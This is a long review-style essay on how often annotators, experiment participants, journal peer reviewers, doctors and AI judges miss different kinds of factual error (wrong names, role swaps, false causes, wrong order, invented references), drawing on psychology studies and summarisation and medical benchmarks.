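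For the main annotation, three Upwork annotators who had passed a pilot test judged every sentence of the 96 summaries and explained each error they found. Their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.85, well above the 0.58 for the 2021 news annotations. A summary counted as faulty if at least two annotators flagged the same sentence, and 35 summaries did. Researchers would usually accept such labels as correct.

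Three of the authors then judged each summary as a whole, without seeing the annotators' labels. At first, all three agreed on only 46 percent of the summaries, compared with about 26 percent expected by chance. They may have agreed so much less than the annotators did on single sentences because noticing one more error anywhere in a summary can change the verdict on all of it. They settled their differences by discussion and judged 43 summaries faulty, including 19 that the annotators had passed. However, the authors had missed 11 that the annotators had caught.

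A third group checked possible errors suggested by GPT-4. After the authors removed false alarms, the total came to 60 faulty summaries. Of those, the annotators had caught 58 percent and the authors 72 percent.

The overlap between the two unaided searches gives a rough estimate of how many faulty summaries there were in all. The annotators found 35 and the authors 43, with 24 on both lists. The authors therefore caught 24 of the annotators' 35. If the two searches were independent, the authors would have caught the same proportion of all the faulty summaries:

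total ≈ 43 / (24 / 35) ≈ 63

This is close to the 60 the researchers identified. But as with the basketball reports, the searches are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true total is probably higher.

### Overlooked or open to interpretation

Some disagreements about stories come from real ambiguity. In a follow-up study, *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) went back to the same summaries and judged that most of the claims labelled unfaithful were also open to interpretation. One summary described an abduction by aliens, but the story mentioned only strange figures. Many readers accept "aliens" as a reasonable inference, while others correctly object that the story never confirms it.

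To test how much ambiguity affects agreement, the researchers had a language model write clear versions of ambiguous claims and ambiguous versions of clear ones. All three annotators agreed on 56 percent of the clear claims and 27 percent of the ambiguous ones. Ambiguity therefore causes many disagreements but not all of them, since the annotators still disagreed on 44 percent of the clear claims. The researchers attribute many of those disagreements to annotator error.

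Their results also suggest that the kappa of 0.85 was unusually high. In a set of the original model-written claims, all three annotators agreed on 73 percent. At that rate, pairs of annotators agree on at most 82 percent of claims on average, so kappa must be below 0.82.

### Which errors were easy and which were hard

*STORYSUMM* includes six examples of errors that all three groups caught and six that only one group caught. It explains each error but does not sort them by type, so the last column of the table applies the categories used for news summaries, with role swaps, numbers and order listed separately.

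| Caught by | In the summary | In the story | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | The narrator gets 15 silver coins for a gold one. | The narrator gets 3. | Number |
| All three groups | The narrator only thinks about suicide. | The narrator pulls the trigger. | Predicate |
| All three groups | A boy knows what is happening to his sister. | He has to ask their father. | Predicate |
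| All three groups | "He" learns that a girl is in hospital. | "He" is a dog and doesn't know. | Predicate |
| All three groups | Daniel agrees to rehab when he first wakes in hospital. | He agrees after waking a second time. | Temporal order |
| All three groups | A beam of light takes a man from his car. | Nothing places him in a car. | Unsupported addition |
| One group | Jane makes Margot throw tracking devices out of a window. | Margot gathers them and Jane throws them. | Role swap |
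| One group | A man calls the protagonist "Karen". | His husband does. | Entity swap |
| One group | A killer prepares a meal for his victim. | The meal is for himself. | Entity (wrong recipient) |
| One group | The male narrator is sometimes "she". | He is a man throughout. | Wrong pronoun |
| One group | A terrier's name is Tomorrow. | The dog only believes that it is. | Belief stated as fact |
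| One group | A rescue team is about to leave when the radio comes on. | Nothing suggests that the team is leaving. | Unsupported addition |

Three of the six hard examples give a character a part that belongs to someone else in the story. The Jane and Margot example is a role swap, since both women belong in the sentence but Margot gets Jane's part. In the "Karen" example, a man gets his husband's line, and in the meal example, the victim becomes a guest. The 2021 scheme would class all three as entity errors, so entity errors are not always easy to catch. A reviewer who only checked that each character appears in the story would miss all three. Among the easy examples, only the one about the boy could be read as naming the wrong person, if his father does know what is happening.

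Errors of the same type could be easy or hard to catch. The man's car and the rescue team's departure are both unsupported additions, but all three groups caught the first and only one caught the second. Errors of order can be easy to catch too. Daniel's agreement to go to rehab really happens, but the summary places it too early. None of the examples has a false causal link. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate their findings, so we cannot use them to estimate how often each type of error is missed.

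Neither the medical study nor the story study reports recall for the full set of error types. Cecil and Freedman sorted the comments on suspect sections by subject, such as numbers, citations and "other medical information". That last category applied to between half and two-thirds of the faulty sections. It covers both invented treatments and incorrect symptoms, and the practitioner also used it for the comment about ulcerative colitis, where the mistake was a false cause.

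Subbiah and colleagues also think that the easy errors tend to concern the main events of a story, while the hard ones concern smaller details or subtle changes of meaning that readers skip over. The suicide attempt fits this description, but all three groups caught the error in the number of silver coins, which is a small detail. If the importance of a detail affects whether readers notice an error in it, a fair comparison of error types would require planting each type in equally important parts of the text.

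## Do readers notice a wrong name sooner than a wrong role, cause or order?

Psychologists have long run controlled experiments in which they change one word in a sentence, or swap two nouns, and keep everything else the same. Collections of faulty summaries do not allow this control. But nearly all of these psychologists have studied one kind of error at a time, with a task designed for it. We can learn from their work why readers overlook a wrong name or a swapped role, but it is harder to tell which of the two they overlook more often.

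### A wrong name that fits the story

When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this effect the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson described in 1981. To rule out ignorance, researchers usually test whether participants know the correct fact, and count a miss only if they do.

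Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulated two decades of these experiments. In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, participants saw each question on a screen for five seconds and missed the wrong word 52 percent of the time, though there were only four such questions. When participants judged statements as true or false instead of answering questions, they missed it about 27 percent of the time. Participants in Büttner's own experiments also missed the wrong word more often in questions than in statements. A reviewer judges statements, so the lower figure is probably more relevant.

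People miss a wrong name more often when it resembles the right one. In a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul in 1990, participants accepted 29 percent of false statements when the wrong term was closely related to the correct one, and 16 percent when it was less closely related. In 2000, Shafto and MacKay found that people miss even more wrong names when the names also sound alike. Their participants, who heard the questions, caught 91 percent of unrelated names, 70 percent of names with a related meaning and 51 percent of names that resembled the right one in both meaning and sound. Shafto and MacKay did not check what participants knew, so ignorance may explain some of these misses.

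A wrong word is also easier to miss when it fits the situation. In 1993, Barton and Sanford used a questionnaire about social issues to ask people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. When the crash involved a plane, 26 to 46 percent noticed that survivors do not need burying, depending on the wording. When it involved a bicycle, 73 to 93 percent noticed. The wrong word was the same, but people expect burials after a plane crash and not after a bicycle accident. In another version, they asked where to bury "the surviving dead", and only 23 percent of participants objected, although the phrase contradicts itself.

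### Why a near match passes

The leading explanation is partial matching, which Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) set out in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*. A person reading the question about the ark recalls what they know about the story and checks whether each term in the question matches that memory closely enough. Moses often passes because he is a biblical figure like Noah, while Richard Nixon never would. How close the match must be depends on the situation.

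This way of reading is usually sensible, because people seldom see a fact worded exactly as they learned it. A reader who required an exact match would fail to recognise most true statements.

Reder and Kusbit had tested three other explanations in 1991. The first was that people notice the error but politely answer the question they think the speaker meant. If so, spotting errors should be easier than ignoring them, but participants were faster and more accurate when they only had to answer the intended question. Participants in other studies also accepted false statements when their only task was to judge them true or false, which politeness would not explain.

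Skipping over the wrong word doesn't seem to explain why people miss the error. Reder and Kusbit showed the questions one word at a time and recorded how long participants spent on each word. If anything, participants spent longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it.

The third explanation was that people fail to retrieve the correct fact from memory. To test this, the researchers had participants study the relevant facts beforehand. They then answered faster and knew more of the answers, but caught no more of the errors. This suggests that having just read the correct version does not by itself help a reviewer catch an error that closely resembles it.

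Drawing attention to the difference between the two terms did help. In the last experiment by Kamas and colleagues, some participants first answered a question that stressed how the wrong term differed from the right one. According to Büttner's table, they caught 59 percent of the errors, compared with 48 percent after a question about what the two terms had in common and 47 percent after an irrelevant question. Kamas and colleagues therefore think that people match individual features of a person or thing, so they can miss a swap if they never consider the feature that sets the two apart.

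### The part of the sentence that gets attention

The structure of a sentence can affect whether readers notice an error. In 1988, Brédart and Modolo gave French speakers false statements in two forms. Participants accepted 9 percent of those worded like "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind", which makes the wrong name the main point, or focus, of the sentence. They accepted 34 percent of those worded like "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took".

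Baker and Wagner found a similar effect in 1987 with a task much closer to reviewing. Participants read short informative paragraphs and underlined anything false. They found 80 percent of the errors in main clauses and 69 percent of those in subordinate clauses. When the researchers instead joined two clauses with "and", so that neither was subordinate, participants found 78 percent of errors in the first and 79 percent in the second. An error is therefore somewhat easier to miss in a subordinate clause than in a main clause.

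Emphasis may also make people more willing to object, whether or not it helps them tell true from false. Kamas and colleagues tested this by having students study correct facts with one word in capitals, then answer 72 questions, half of which contained a wrong term. Students caught 75 percent of the wrong terms when the capitals had been on the word that the wrong term later replaced ("NOAH took two animals"), and 63 percent when they had been on the answer ("TWO"). But they also objected slightly more often to sound questions in the first case, 4 percent of the time instead of 3. After accounting for these false alarms, the researchers found no significant difference in how well the students told sound questions from faulty ones.

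Participants who only had to look for wrong terms also caught more of them (62 percent) than those who had to answer the questions as well (40 percent). Büttner attributes at least part of this gap, too, to how readily people objected. In a later experiment that put the capitals in the question itself, emphasis did improve people's ability to detect errors, and it also changed how readily they objected. Comparing only the share of errors caught would not separate these two effects.

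Another method measures how much detail readers keep in mind without using false statements. In 2004, Sturt, Sanford, Stewart and Dawydiak had people read a short passage twice and say whether any word had changed the second time. One version of a passage might raise the question of which man got into trouble, then report that police arrested the man with the hat, which makes "hat" the important word. Another version raises only the question of what happened that night. According to Sanford, Sanford and colleagues' summary in *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load*, readers noticed changes more readily when the context singled out the changed word, and they seemed to keep finer distinctions of meaning for it. Sanford found a similar effect of focus on memory for spoken sentences.

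The effect does not always appear. *Change detection*, a later study, replaced a noun such as "flower" with "plant", "rose" or the unrelated "prince". People who read both versions in English noticed almost every change, so an effect of focus could not show. Bilingual participants who read the first version in English and the second in French did notice more changes when the original word was focused, and more when the new word was unrelated.

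### Who did what to whom

A role swap keeps the right names, so a reader cannot detect it by checking whether each name belongs in the story. In 2003, Fernanda Ferreira played sentences to English speakers and asked them who had done the action or who it had been done to. People made significantly more mistakes with passive sentences about unlikely events, such as "The angler was caught by the fish", than with plausible passives or with active sentences, whether plausible or not. Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010) replicated this result with the same sentences.

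Ferreira and other colleagues had already proposed that people form only a "good enough" understanding of most sentences. Ferreira and Patson (2007) explain that listeners need to understand a sentence only well enough for their next step, which is usually to give a suitable reply. Knowing that anglers catch fish is often enough for that, so listeners may rely on it instead of working out the grammar.

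This habit can lead a reviewer to correct an error without noticing it. If the source says that a dog bit a man and the summary says that the man bit the dog, a hurried reviewer may understand that the dog bit the man and miss the mistake. Readers also miss the error in the Moses illusion, but there they accept a false detail as written instead of misreading a false sentence as a true one.

But in many role swaps, both versions are plausible. Either of two companies could have sued the other, and in the short-story summaries, either Jane or Margot could have thrown the tracking devices out of the window. General knowledge neither misleads readers in these cases nor exposes the error, so they have to remember or look up who did what. Ferreira's result concerns unlikely events, so we can't use it to estimate how often readers miss these swaps.

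Researchers also disagree about whether people misread the unlikely sentences or understand them and then make a mistake when answering. Riven (2017), in *The Metalinguistic Buffer Effect*, argues that people understand the sentences but go wrong when they judge them later. Cutter, Paterson and Filik (2021) had 60 younger and 60 older adults read that a peasant executed a king, then timed their reading of a second sentence that made sense only if they had understood who died. They reached a similar conclusion, that readers' understanding was more than good enough.

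In *The source of misinterpretation effects*, Weiss, Bader and Meng tracked the eye movements of 32 German speakers. German can mark roles by the form of the article, so a sentence can name a teacher first and still say that a mistake corrected the teacher. With the sentence still in view, participants either named who or what acted or was acted upon, or judged whether the sentence was plausible. Unlikely meanings and unusual word order reduced accuracy much more when participants named the roles than when they judged plausibility. They also read the odd sentences more slowly, which suggests that they generally noticed something unusual even when they later named the wrong person or thing.

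Brain recordings, by contrast, suggest that readers who misread a reversed role may not notice anything odd. In *Event plausibility influences language comprehension in reversal anomalies*, Arkhipova, Vasishth and Rabovsky had 159 people read German sentences in which, for example, a surfer attacked a shark. When participants understood the sentence correctly, their brains showed a larger response of a kind that researchers associate with reanalysing a sentence. When they took the shark to be the attacker, there was no such increase, as if they had read an ordinary sentence about a shark attack. In the earlier *(Mis)interpretations of implausible passive sentences pattern with N400 amplitudes*, Rabovsky, Matsuki and McRae found that the brain responded similarly to misread implausible passives and to plausible ones.

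These findings are partly compatible. Weiss and colleagues also found that participants spent longer on the odd sentences they later answered correctly, although reading time did not reliably predict accuracy. Some readers probably misread the sentence on the spot, while others notice that it is odd and still give the wrong answer. Asking reviewers whether anything seemed strange might lead the second group to flag the sentence, but would not help the first.

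### Causes that readers supply themselves

Research on causal errors has mostly tested how people interpret causal wording, not whether they notice a false cause. In 2017, Adams and colleagues showed people news headlines that linked two things, such as breastfeeding and children's behaviour, with different verbs and phrases. Participants rated or ranked the headlines by the extent to which one thing caused the other.

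Participants distinguished three levels of causal strength in headlines. They saw "makes" and "increases" as the most causal, followed by "can make" and "can increase", and then by "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with", which they did not consistently tell apart. Scientists use "might cause" to propose that one thing produces the other, but "associated with" to report only that the two occur together.

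According to Fradera's (2017) summary of the study for the British Psychological Society, the team reanalysed data from 2014 on press releases and news coverage, and counted an article as exaggerated only if readers were likely to understand it as making a stronger claim. By that standard, only a fifth of articles were exaggerated.

A lay reader who compares an article with its source would therefore probably notice if "linked to" had become "makes", but not if it had become "might cause". The second change is an error by a scientist's standard, but not by that of a reader who takes both phrases to mean the same thing.

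Readers also infer causes that the text does not state. In 2015, Bleske-Rechek, Morrison and Heidtke gave people short descriptions of research and asked which conclusions followed. Some descriptions were of an experiment, which can support a causal conclusion, and others were of a study that only observed a relationship. Participants drew causal conclusions equally often from both kinds. They drew them more often when the cause seemed intuitive.

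A reviewer with this habit would find it hard to catch an unsupported "because", since they would already have inferred the cause from the source and would judge a summary that states it to be faithful. Annotators of news summaries made a similar mistake when a summary used a pronoun without saying who it meant and they mentally filled in the name. However, the experiments on this habit concern scientific findings. They do not measure how often readers miss a false link between two events in a story, like the airport summary that wrongly linked Vanessa's booking to the returning students.

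### Slowing down without noticing

Errors of order show most clearly why it matters how researchers define "noticing". Suppose that in a story, Ben leaves the house before Anna arrives, but a few sentences later she greets him at the door. A reader could slow down at the greeting, feel that something is odd, or be able to say what is wrong, but only the last would be useful in a review.

In *Using temporal information to construct, update, and retrieve situation models of narratives*, Rinck, Hähnel and Becker (2001) describe four experiments on how readers keep track of time while picturing the events of a story. Readers worked out the order of events even when the story only implied it, and an inconsistent order prevented them from forming a single coherent picture of what had happened. In the fourth experiment, readers took longer over a passage with an inconsistent order even if they could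 not report the inconsistency afterwards.

So readers can be sensitive to a wrong order without being able to point it out. The same was true of wrong names, since Reder and Kusbit's participants did not hurry through the words they failed to question. Measuring detection by reading times would therefore count some errors as caught that readers would never have flagged.

The stories in these experiments also contradicted themselves, but most summaries with events in the wrong order don't. If a summary says scientists ran successful vaccine trials and then picked a candidate vaccine, readers may spot the mistake from general knowledge. But if it says a company announced layoffs before its chief executive resigned, when the resignation came first, both versions make sense. Readers have no reason to slow down, and they could find the error only by comparing the summary with the source.

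### Comparing the results

The experiments differ in what participants did and in what they had to compare the text with:

| Kind of error | Participants' task | What they compared the text with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name or noun | Answer questions, or judge statements true or false | Their own knowledge | About 52% missed in questions and 27% in statements, in the original experiments |
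| False information in a paragraph | Underline it | Their own knowledge | 69–80% found |
| Unlikely roles | Say who acted or was acted upon | The sentence itself | More mistakes with unlikely passives |
| Causal wording | Rate or rank headlines | Other headlines | "Might cause" and "linked to" not consistently distinguished |
| Inconsistent order | Read a story | Earlier parts of the story | Slower reading, even without a report |

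Only the first two rows give detection rates, and neither is for errors of role, cause or order, so we can't conclude that readers notice a wrong name sooner than these other errors. Detection also varies widely within a single kind of error. When Barton and Sanford changed the accident and some of the wording around it, the share of people who noticed the same wrong word ranged from 26 to 93 percent. Researchers could therefore find wrong names easier or harder to notice than role swaps, depending on how obvious they made each error.

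A pilot study in Büttner's thesis comes closest to a fair comparison. Fifteen participants judged 40 statements, ten each for names, other nouns, verbs and adjectives. In the false versions, for example, Snow White slept for a hundred years, elephants were the largest aquatic mammals, and washing two pairs of socks helped to avoid blisters. Participants accepted 7.4 percent of the wrong names, 4.1 percent of the wrong nouns, 7.8 percent of the wrong verbs and 5.9 percent of the wrong adjectives. The differences were not statistically significant.

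But these rates correspond to only about 6 to 11 misses for each kind of word, so the study could have detected only a very large difference. Many of the wrong words were also too easy to spot. Participants saw every statement in three versions, and some said the repetition drew their attention to the word that had changed. Büttner had to drop two statements, one because its "false" version, in which the eruption of Vesuvius caused the evacuation of Pompeii, was also true.

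The pilot's verbs and adjectives extend the comparison beyond names, but it did not include swapped roles, false links between events or events in the wrong order. Kaiser tested whether adding a typo or a missing word affects how well people detect a Moses-type error, but did not test the effect of adding another factual distortion.

Burnsky and Staub tested a role swap and a wrong noun in separate versions of the unfinished sentence "The surfer saw which fish the shark had". For the role swap they exchanged the fish and the shark, and for the wrong noun they replaced the shark with a sailor. These sentences would suit a direct comparison of the two kinds of error, but the researchers asked participants to supply the next words, not to look for mistakes.

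## How well do professional reviewers catch errors in their own field?

Professional reviewers know their subject and, unlike most participants in the psychology experiments, have agreed to look for faults. Even so, reviewers for medical journals found about a third or fewer of the serious flaws that researchers planted in manuscripts, and reviewers for a leading AI conference let through references to papers that do not exist. Some errors get through because reviewers examine them but fail to recognise them, and others because nobody checks.

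### Planted flaws in journal manuscripts

The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, has tested its own reviewers several times. In one trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004) planted nine major and five minor flaws in each of three published reports of randomised studies. The reviewers who agreed to take part, about 600 in all, knew that the papers belonged to a study.

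On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major flaws in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a recall of 29 to 33 percent (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*).

Training helped a little. After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop and another did a package of exercises at home. On the second paper, these groups found 2.96 and 3.14 major flaws, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the difference was no longer significant. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

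Reviewers caught some flaws much more often than others. In all three papers, they most often noticed a biased method of randomisation, the procedure that assigns participants to treatments by chance. They were especially likely to miss flaws concerning the study's context. Randomisation is one of the first things a reviewer of such a study learns to examine, which may explain the difference.

Most of these flaws, however, are not factual distortions. A manuscript can accurately describe a biased method of randomisation, and the reviewer then has to recognise a bad method rather than a false statement.

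In an experiment published in 1998, Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers of the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented manuscript about a migraine treatment, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. Of the roughly 200 who returned a review, 68 percent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Of the errors in these experiments, this is the most similar to a false causal link, because a paper on a treatment usually concludes that the treatment caused an improvement, and that conclusion can be wrong even if the paper reports every result correctly.

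Reviewers don't seem especially bad at checking conclusions, since 32 percent noticed the unsupported ones and reviewers found about 34 percent of major errors overall. That overall figure is an average weighted by group size. Reviewers who recommended rejection found 39 percent of the major errors, those who recommended revision found 30 percent, and the few who recommended acceptance found 17 percent.

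In a 1998 *BMJ* experiment, Godlee and colleagues planted eight weaknesses in a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two.

### Reviewers who stop early

Reviewers may notice more problems than they report. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, described sending a paper with eight planted errors to 300 reviewers, none of whom spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, one of those reviewers, recalled in a letter to Times Higher Education telling the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller report. In a count of reported errors, Greenhalgh would appear to have missed at least five of the eight.

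Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may also have stopped looking once they had found enough to justify rejecting a paper, but this cannot explain all the misses. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40 percent of them mentioned the biased randomisation, compared with over 60 percent of those who recommended rejection.

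Reviewers may miss an error because they didn't check for it or because they didn't recognise it. Researchers can find out which by directing them to each item in turn. If reviewers then find the error, they could probably have recognised it all along. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compares what journals' usual reviewers picked up with the answers of early-career reviewers who were directed in this way. The early-career reviewers used an online tool that asked, item by item, whether a trial report gave the necessary information on matters such as outcomes and randomisation.

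| | Early-career reviewers with the tool | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate items found | 84% | 19% |
| Adequate items wrongly criticised | 37% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | 73% | 49% |

Usual peer review did no better than chance by balanced accuracy, mainly because reviewers seldom raised these items. Part of the tool's advantage came from reviewers objecting more readily when they used it. But the early-career reviewers also found 76 percent of inadequate descriptions of how researchers had generated the random sequence, compared with 34 percent for usual review, without a significant change in false alarms. On that item, at least, usual reviewers probably missed many problems because they didn't check for them.

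The study concerns missing information, so its findings may not apply to false statements. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check for missing information probably make little or no difference to how complete the published reports are.

### Doctors reading clinical notes

Testing doctors who have been told to look for an error gives a better view of what they fail to recognise. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 3,848 short clinical texts, each either correct or containing one planted error. Most came from medical exam questions, and the errors in these were wrong answers written into the description of the patient. The other 488 were real notes from three US hospital systems. In half of these, medical students replaced a term with a similar but wrong one, making sure the new version contradicted at least two other parts of the note.

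Two doctors reviewed 569 notes from the test set, deciding whether each contained an error and, if so, finding and correcting the faulty sentence. For 80 percent of notes, the first doctor was right about whether there was an error; the second was right for 72 percent. The most accurate AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 70 percent on the full test set. The models tested date from 2024, so these results do not show how doctors compare with current models.

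The table shows recall by type of error, crediting a reviewer for any faulty note that they flagged.

| Type of error | Faulty notes in the full test set | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 174 | 83% | 72% | 60% | 97% |
| Management (the next step in care) | 168 | 83% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
| Treatment | 58 | 72% | 73% | 60% | 93% |
| Drug therapy | 57 | 80% | 82% | 70% | 96% |
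| Organism causing the disease | 18 | 73% | 43% | 83% | 100% |

OpenAI's o1-preview was correct about only 67 percent of notes overall, despite its large apparent lead. Given its recall, this implies it wrongly flagged about 62 percent of the sound notes. Its balanced accuracy was about 67 percent, slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 70 percent.

No type of error was clearly hardest for both doctors. The second doctor's 43 percent for organisms rests on very few notes. The test set had only 18 of this type, and the percentages fit 3 of 7 for this doctor and 8 of 11 for the other. This category is also less relevant to causal-link errors than its name suggests, because the error is a wrong name for the bacterium or virus, much like a wrong drug name. All five types usually put a wrong term in an otherwise sensible note, so *MEDEC* cannot show whether doctors miss role swaps or wrong ordering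 more often. *MedErrBench* (2026), a later benchmark in English, Chinese and Arabic, criticises *MEDEC*'s narrow range of error types.

Both *MEDEC* doctors caught a much larger share of errors than the medical professionals who checked chatbot answers, who found only about one in nine. The tasks differed in many ways, but the *MEDEC* doctors read short texts with at most one error each and had to give a verdict on every text, so the errors they still missed are more likely to be ones they read but did not recognize as errors.

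In one note, a 50-year-old woman with heartburn, fatigue, pale skin and a low blood count has a test for blood in her stool. The test is the planted error. The correct step in the answer key is an endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the gut with a camera. Both doctors were looking for an error, but neither spotted this one. The first flagged the note for lack of a follow-up to an earlier cervical biopsy, and the second passed it. Some doctors might dispute that the stool test is an error.

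A reviewer can also notice that a note is inconsistent but correct the wrong part. In another example, a young man collapses during a baseball game, and the note lists the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but records no heart murmur. Both doctors corrected the diagnosis to a disease of the heart muscle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead kept the false diagnosis and changed the correct examination finding, adding the murmur that aortic stenosis usually causes.

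The first doctor may have had similar trouble with the hospital notes. This doctor correctly judged whether a note contained an error 76 percent of the time, but was right about the erroneous sentence only 42 percent of the time. Every planted error in these notes contradicted other passages, so a reader who noticed the contradiction could easily have marked one of those passages instead.

Some notes may have been impossible to judge. When *MExAS* (2026), a test of exhaustive search by AI agents, selected 531 *MEDEC* texts for reuse, it removed 48 because they referred to a missing figure. A doctor may miss an error in such a note for lack of evidence rather than lack of expertise.

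### Doctors checking AI drafts

In ordinary practice, doctors are not usually told that a text may contain a planted error. More and more of them receive AI-written drafts of messages and notes, which they are supposed to read and correct before sending or signing.

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unchanged. These figures do not show whether the doctors read those drafts carefully and found them convincing or barely read them.

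Doctors can also be effective editors. *For the record*, a review of systems that turn speech into clinical notes, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. Some of these errors are easy to spot because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, and a doctor who was in the room may remember what the patient said. A fluent AI draft has fewer such clues. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

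### References that nobody looked up

References to papers that do not exist have appeared in the proceedings of major AI conferences, though they should be among the easiest errors to catch. A reviewer can check the title, authors and place of publication against public records, usually in one search.

GPTZero, a company that makes tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference. It reported 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1 percent of those it scanned. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the references by their most prominent fault:

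| Fault | Example | What would expose it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | An article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real journal | Searching for the title | 66 |
| True and false details mixed | Real co-authors, but the wrong title and page numbers | Comparing every detail with the record | 27 |
| Link to a different paper | A valid preprint number that belongs to other authors | Opening the link and reading the title | 4 |
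| Unfilled template | "Firstname Lastname and Others" | Reading the reference | 2 |
| Plausible title credited to a probable real researcher | A 2023 article on the inner workings of GPT-2 | Searching for the title | 1 |

Ansari argues that the references got past reviewers because they combined several kinds of deception. For example, a reference might have an invented title that suited the topic and a working link to a different paper. A mismatched link was a secondary fault in another 29 references and could fool a reviewer who clicked without reading. However, Ansari found at least two faults in every reference partly because the method assigned each one a primary and a secondary category. The study also has no record of what the reviewers did.

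The two unfilled templates suggest a simpler explanation, that either no reviewer read those entries or none thought them worth mentioning. A reviewer can see that "Firstname Lastname" is not an author without expertise or a search engine. Authors can also revise a paper after acceptance, so reviewers may never have seen some of the faulty references.

We also cannot calculate a miss rate from the 100 references, because accepted papers contain only the errors that survived review. We do not know how many invented references reviewers caught in other papers or in earlier versions of these.

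Invented references have also appeared in papers at conferences other than NeurIPS. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from three major language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found at least one invented reference in nearly 300 of them. Half of those papers were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that verified cases in the proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

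One reference in the computing education study had a real title and the correct venue, but every author was wrong. The people named were all prominent in the field, so they seem right to a reviewer who knows it, for the same reason that Moses seems right in a question about the ark. Only this kind of reference tests recognition, and even then looking it up would reveal the error.

A wrong name is easy to catch only when someone compares it with the right one. Reviewers of scientific papers spend their limited time mainly on the argument and the methods. In a sample of papers that journals later retracted, reviewers were better at identifying problems with data, methods and results than problems with references or copied text. Their expertise matters less for checking references, which a clerk or a simple program could look up.

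### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation can also name a real paper correctly but misstate what it found. A reviewer who only searches for the title will think the citation is sound. To catch the error, the reviewer has to open the source, find the relevant passage and understand it well enough to see that it does not support the claim. The reviewer must also notice subtle changes in wording, such as "linked to" becoming "might cause".

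Most reviewers will not check such a citation against its source because that takes too long, and some of those who do will accept a claim that is nearly right. *Technical editing of research reports in biomedical journals* (2008), a review of journal editing, concluded that a substantial number of references in biomedical articles are cited or quoted inaccurately, so the problem is older than chatbots. The conference figures don't show how common the problem is because, as Ansari acknowledges, the data would not include a correct-looking citation that subtly misrepresents its source.

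Court filings are a useful comparison because opposing lawyers have good reason to look up every case cited. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in New York, lawyers for an injured passenger cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers searched for the decisions, which required no special insight into aviation law, and told the judge they could not find them.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with false material generated by AI. He distinguishes between invented cases, false quotations, and real cases that a filing misrepresents. Like published corrections, the database includes only errors that somebody noticed, and a court must also have addressed them. Invented cases are easier to expose and harder to defend as a matter of interpretation, so the database probably understates the proportion of errors that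 involve real cases.

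## Which kinds of error do AI reviewers miss?

Many errors in scientific papers survive because no reviewer looks them up. An AI judge usually receives the source and instructions to check the whole text, so its misses depend more on which kinds of error it can recognise. In *LongNovel*, which covers eight types of error, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat caught 82.8 percent of wrong numbers but only 36.3 percent of events in the wrong order.

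Wrong names are the easiest errors for models to identify in one benchmark and among the hardest in another. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers planted, sorted and scored the errors.

### Right events in the wrong order

The *LongNovel* test set has 600 summaries of passages from Chinese and English fiction, half of them faulty. The passages run from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the longest are about as long as a novel. In 156 of the 300 faulty summaries, AI models planted the errors by rewriting human-written summaries, with separate instructions for each type of error. The other 144 contain natural errors made by GPT-4o and two smaller models.

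Two people then checked 204 of the 600 summaries. For each type of error, the table gives a typical planted change, the number of checked summaries with that type of error, and the checkers' agreement.

| Type of error | Typical planted change | Summaries | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A different verb or outcome | 48 | 0.91 |
| Entity | A wrong name, swapped roles or a misdirected pronoun | 44 | 0.95 |
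| Unsupported addition | One invented sentence | 37 | 1.00 |
| Temporal order | Two key events trade places | 34 | 0.82 |
| Causal link | Cause and effect trade places, or "caused" joins unrelated events | 23 | 1.00 |
| Number | "60 minutes" becomes "one minute" | 22 | 1.00 |
| Negation | "Was rescued" becomes "was not rescued", or the reverse | 16 | 0.88 |
| Personal relationship | "His teacher" becomes "his father" | 14 | 1.00 |

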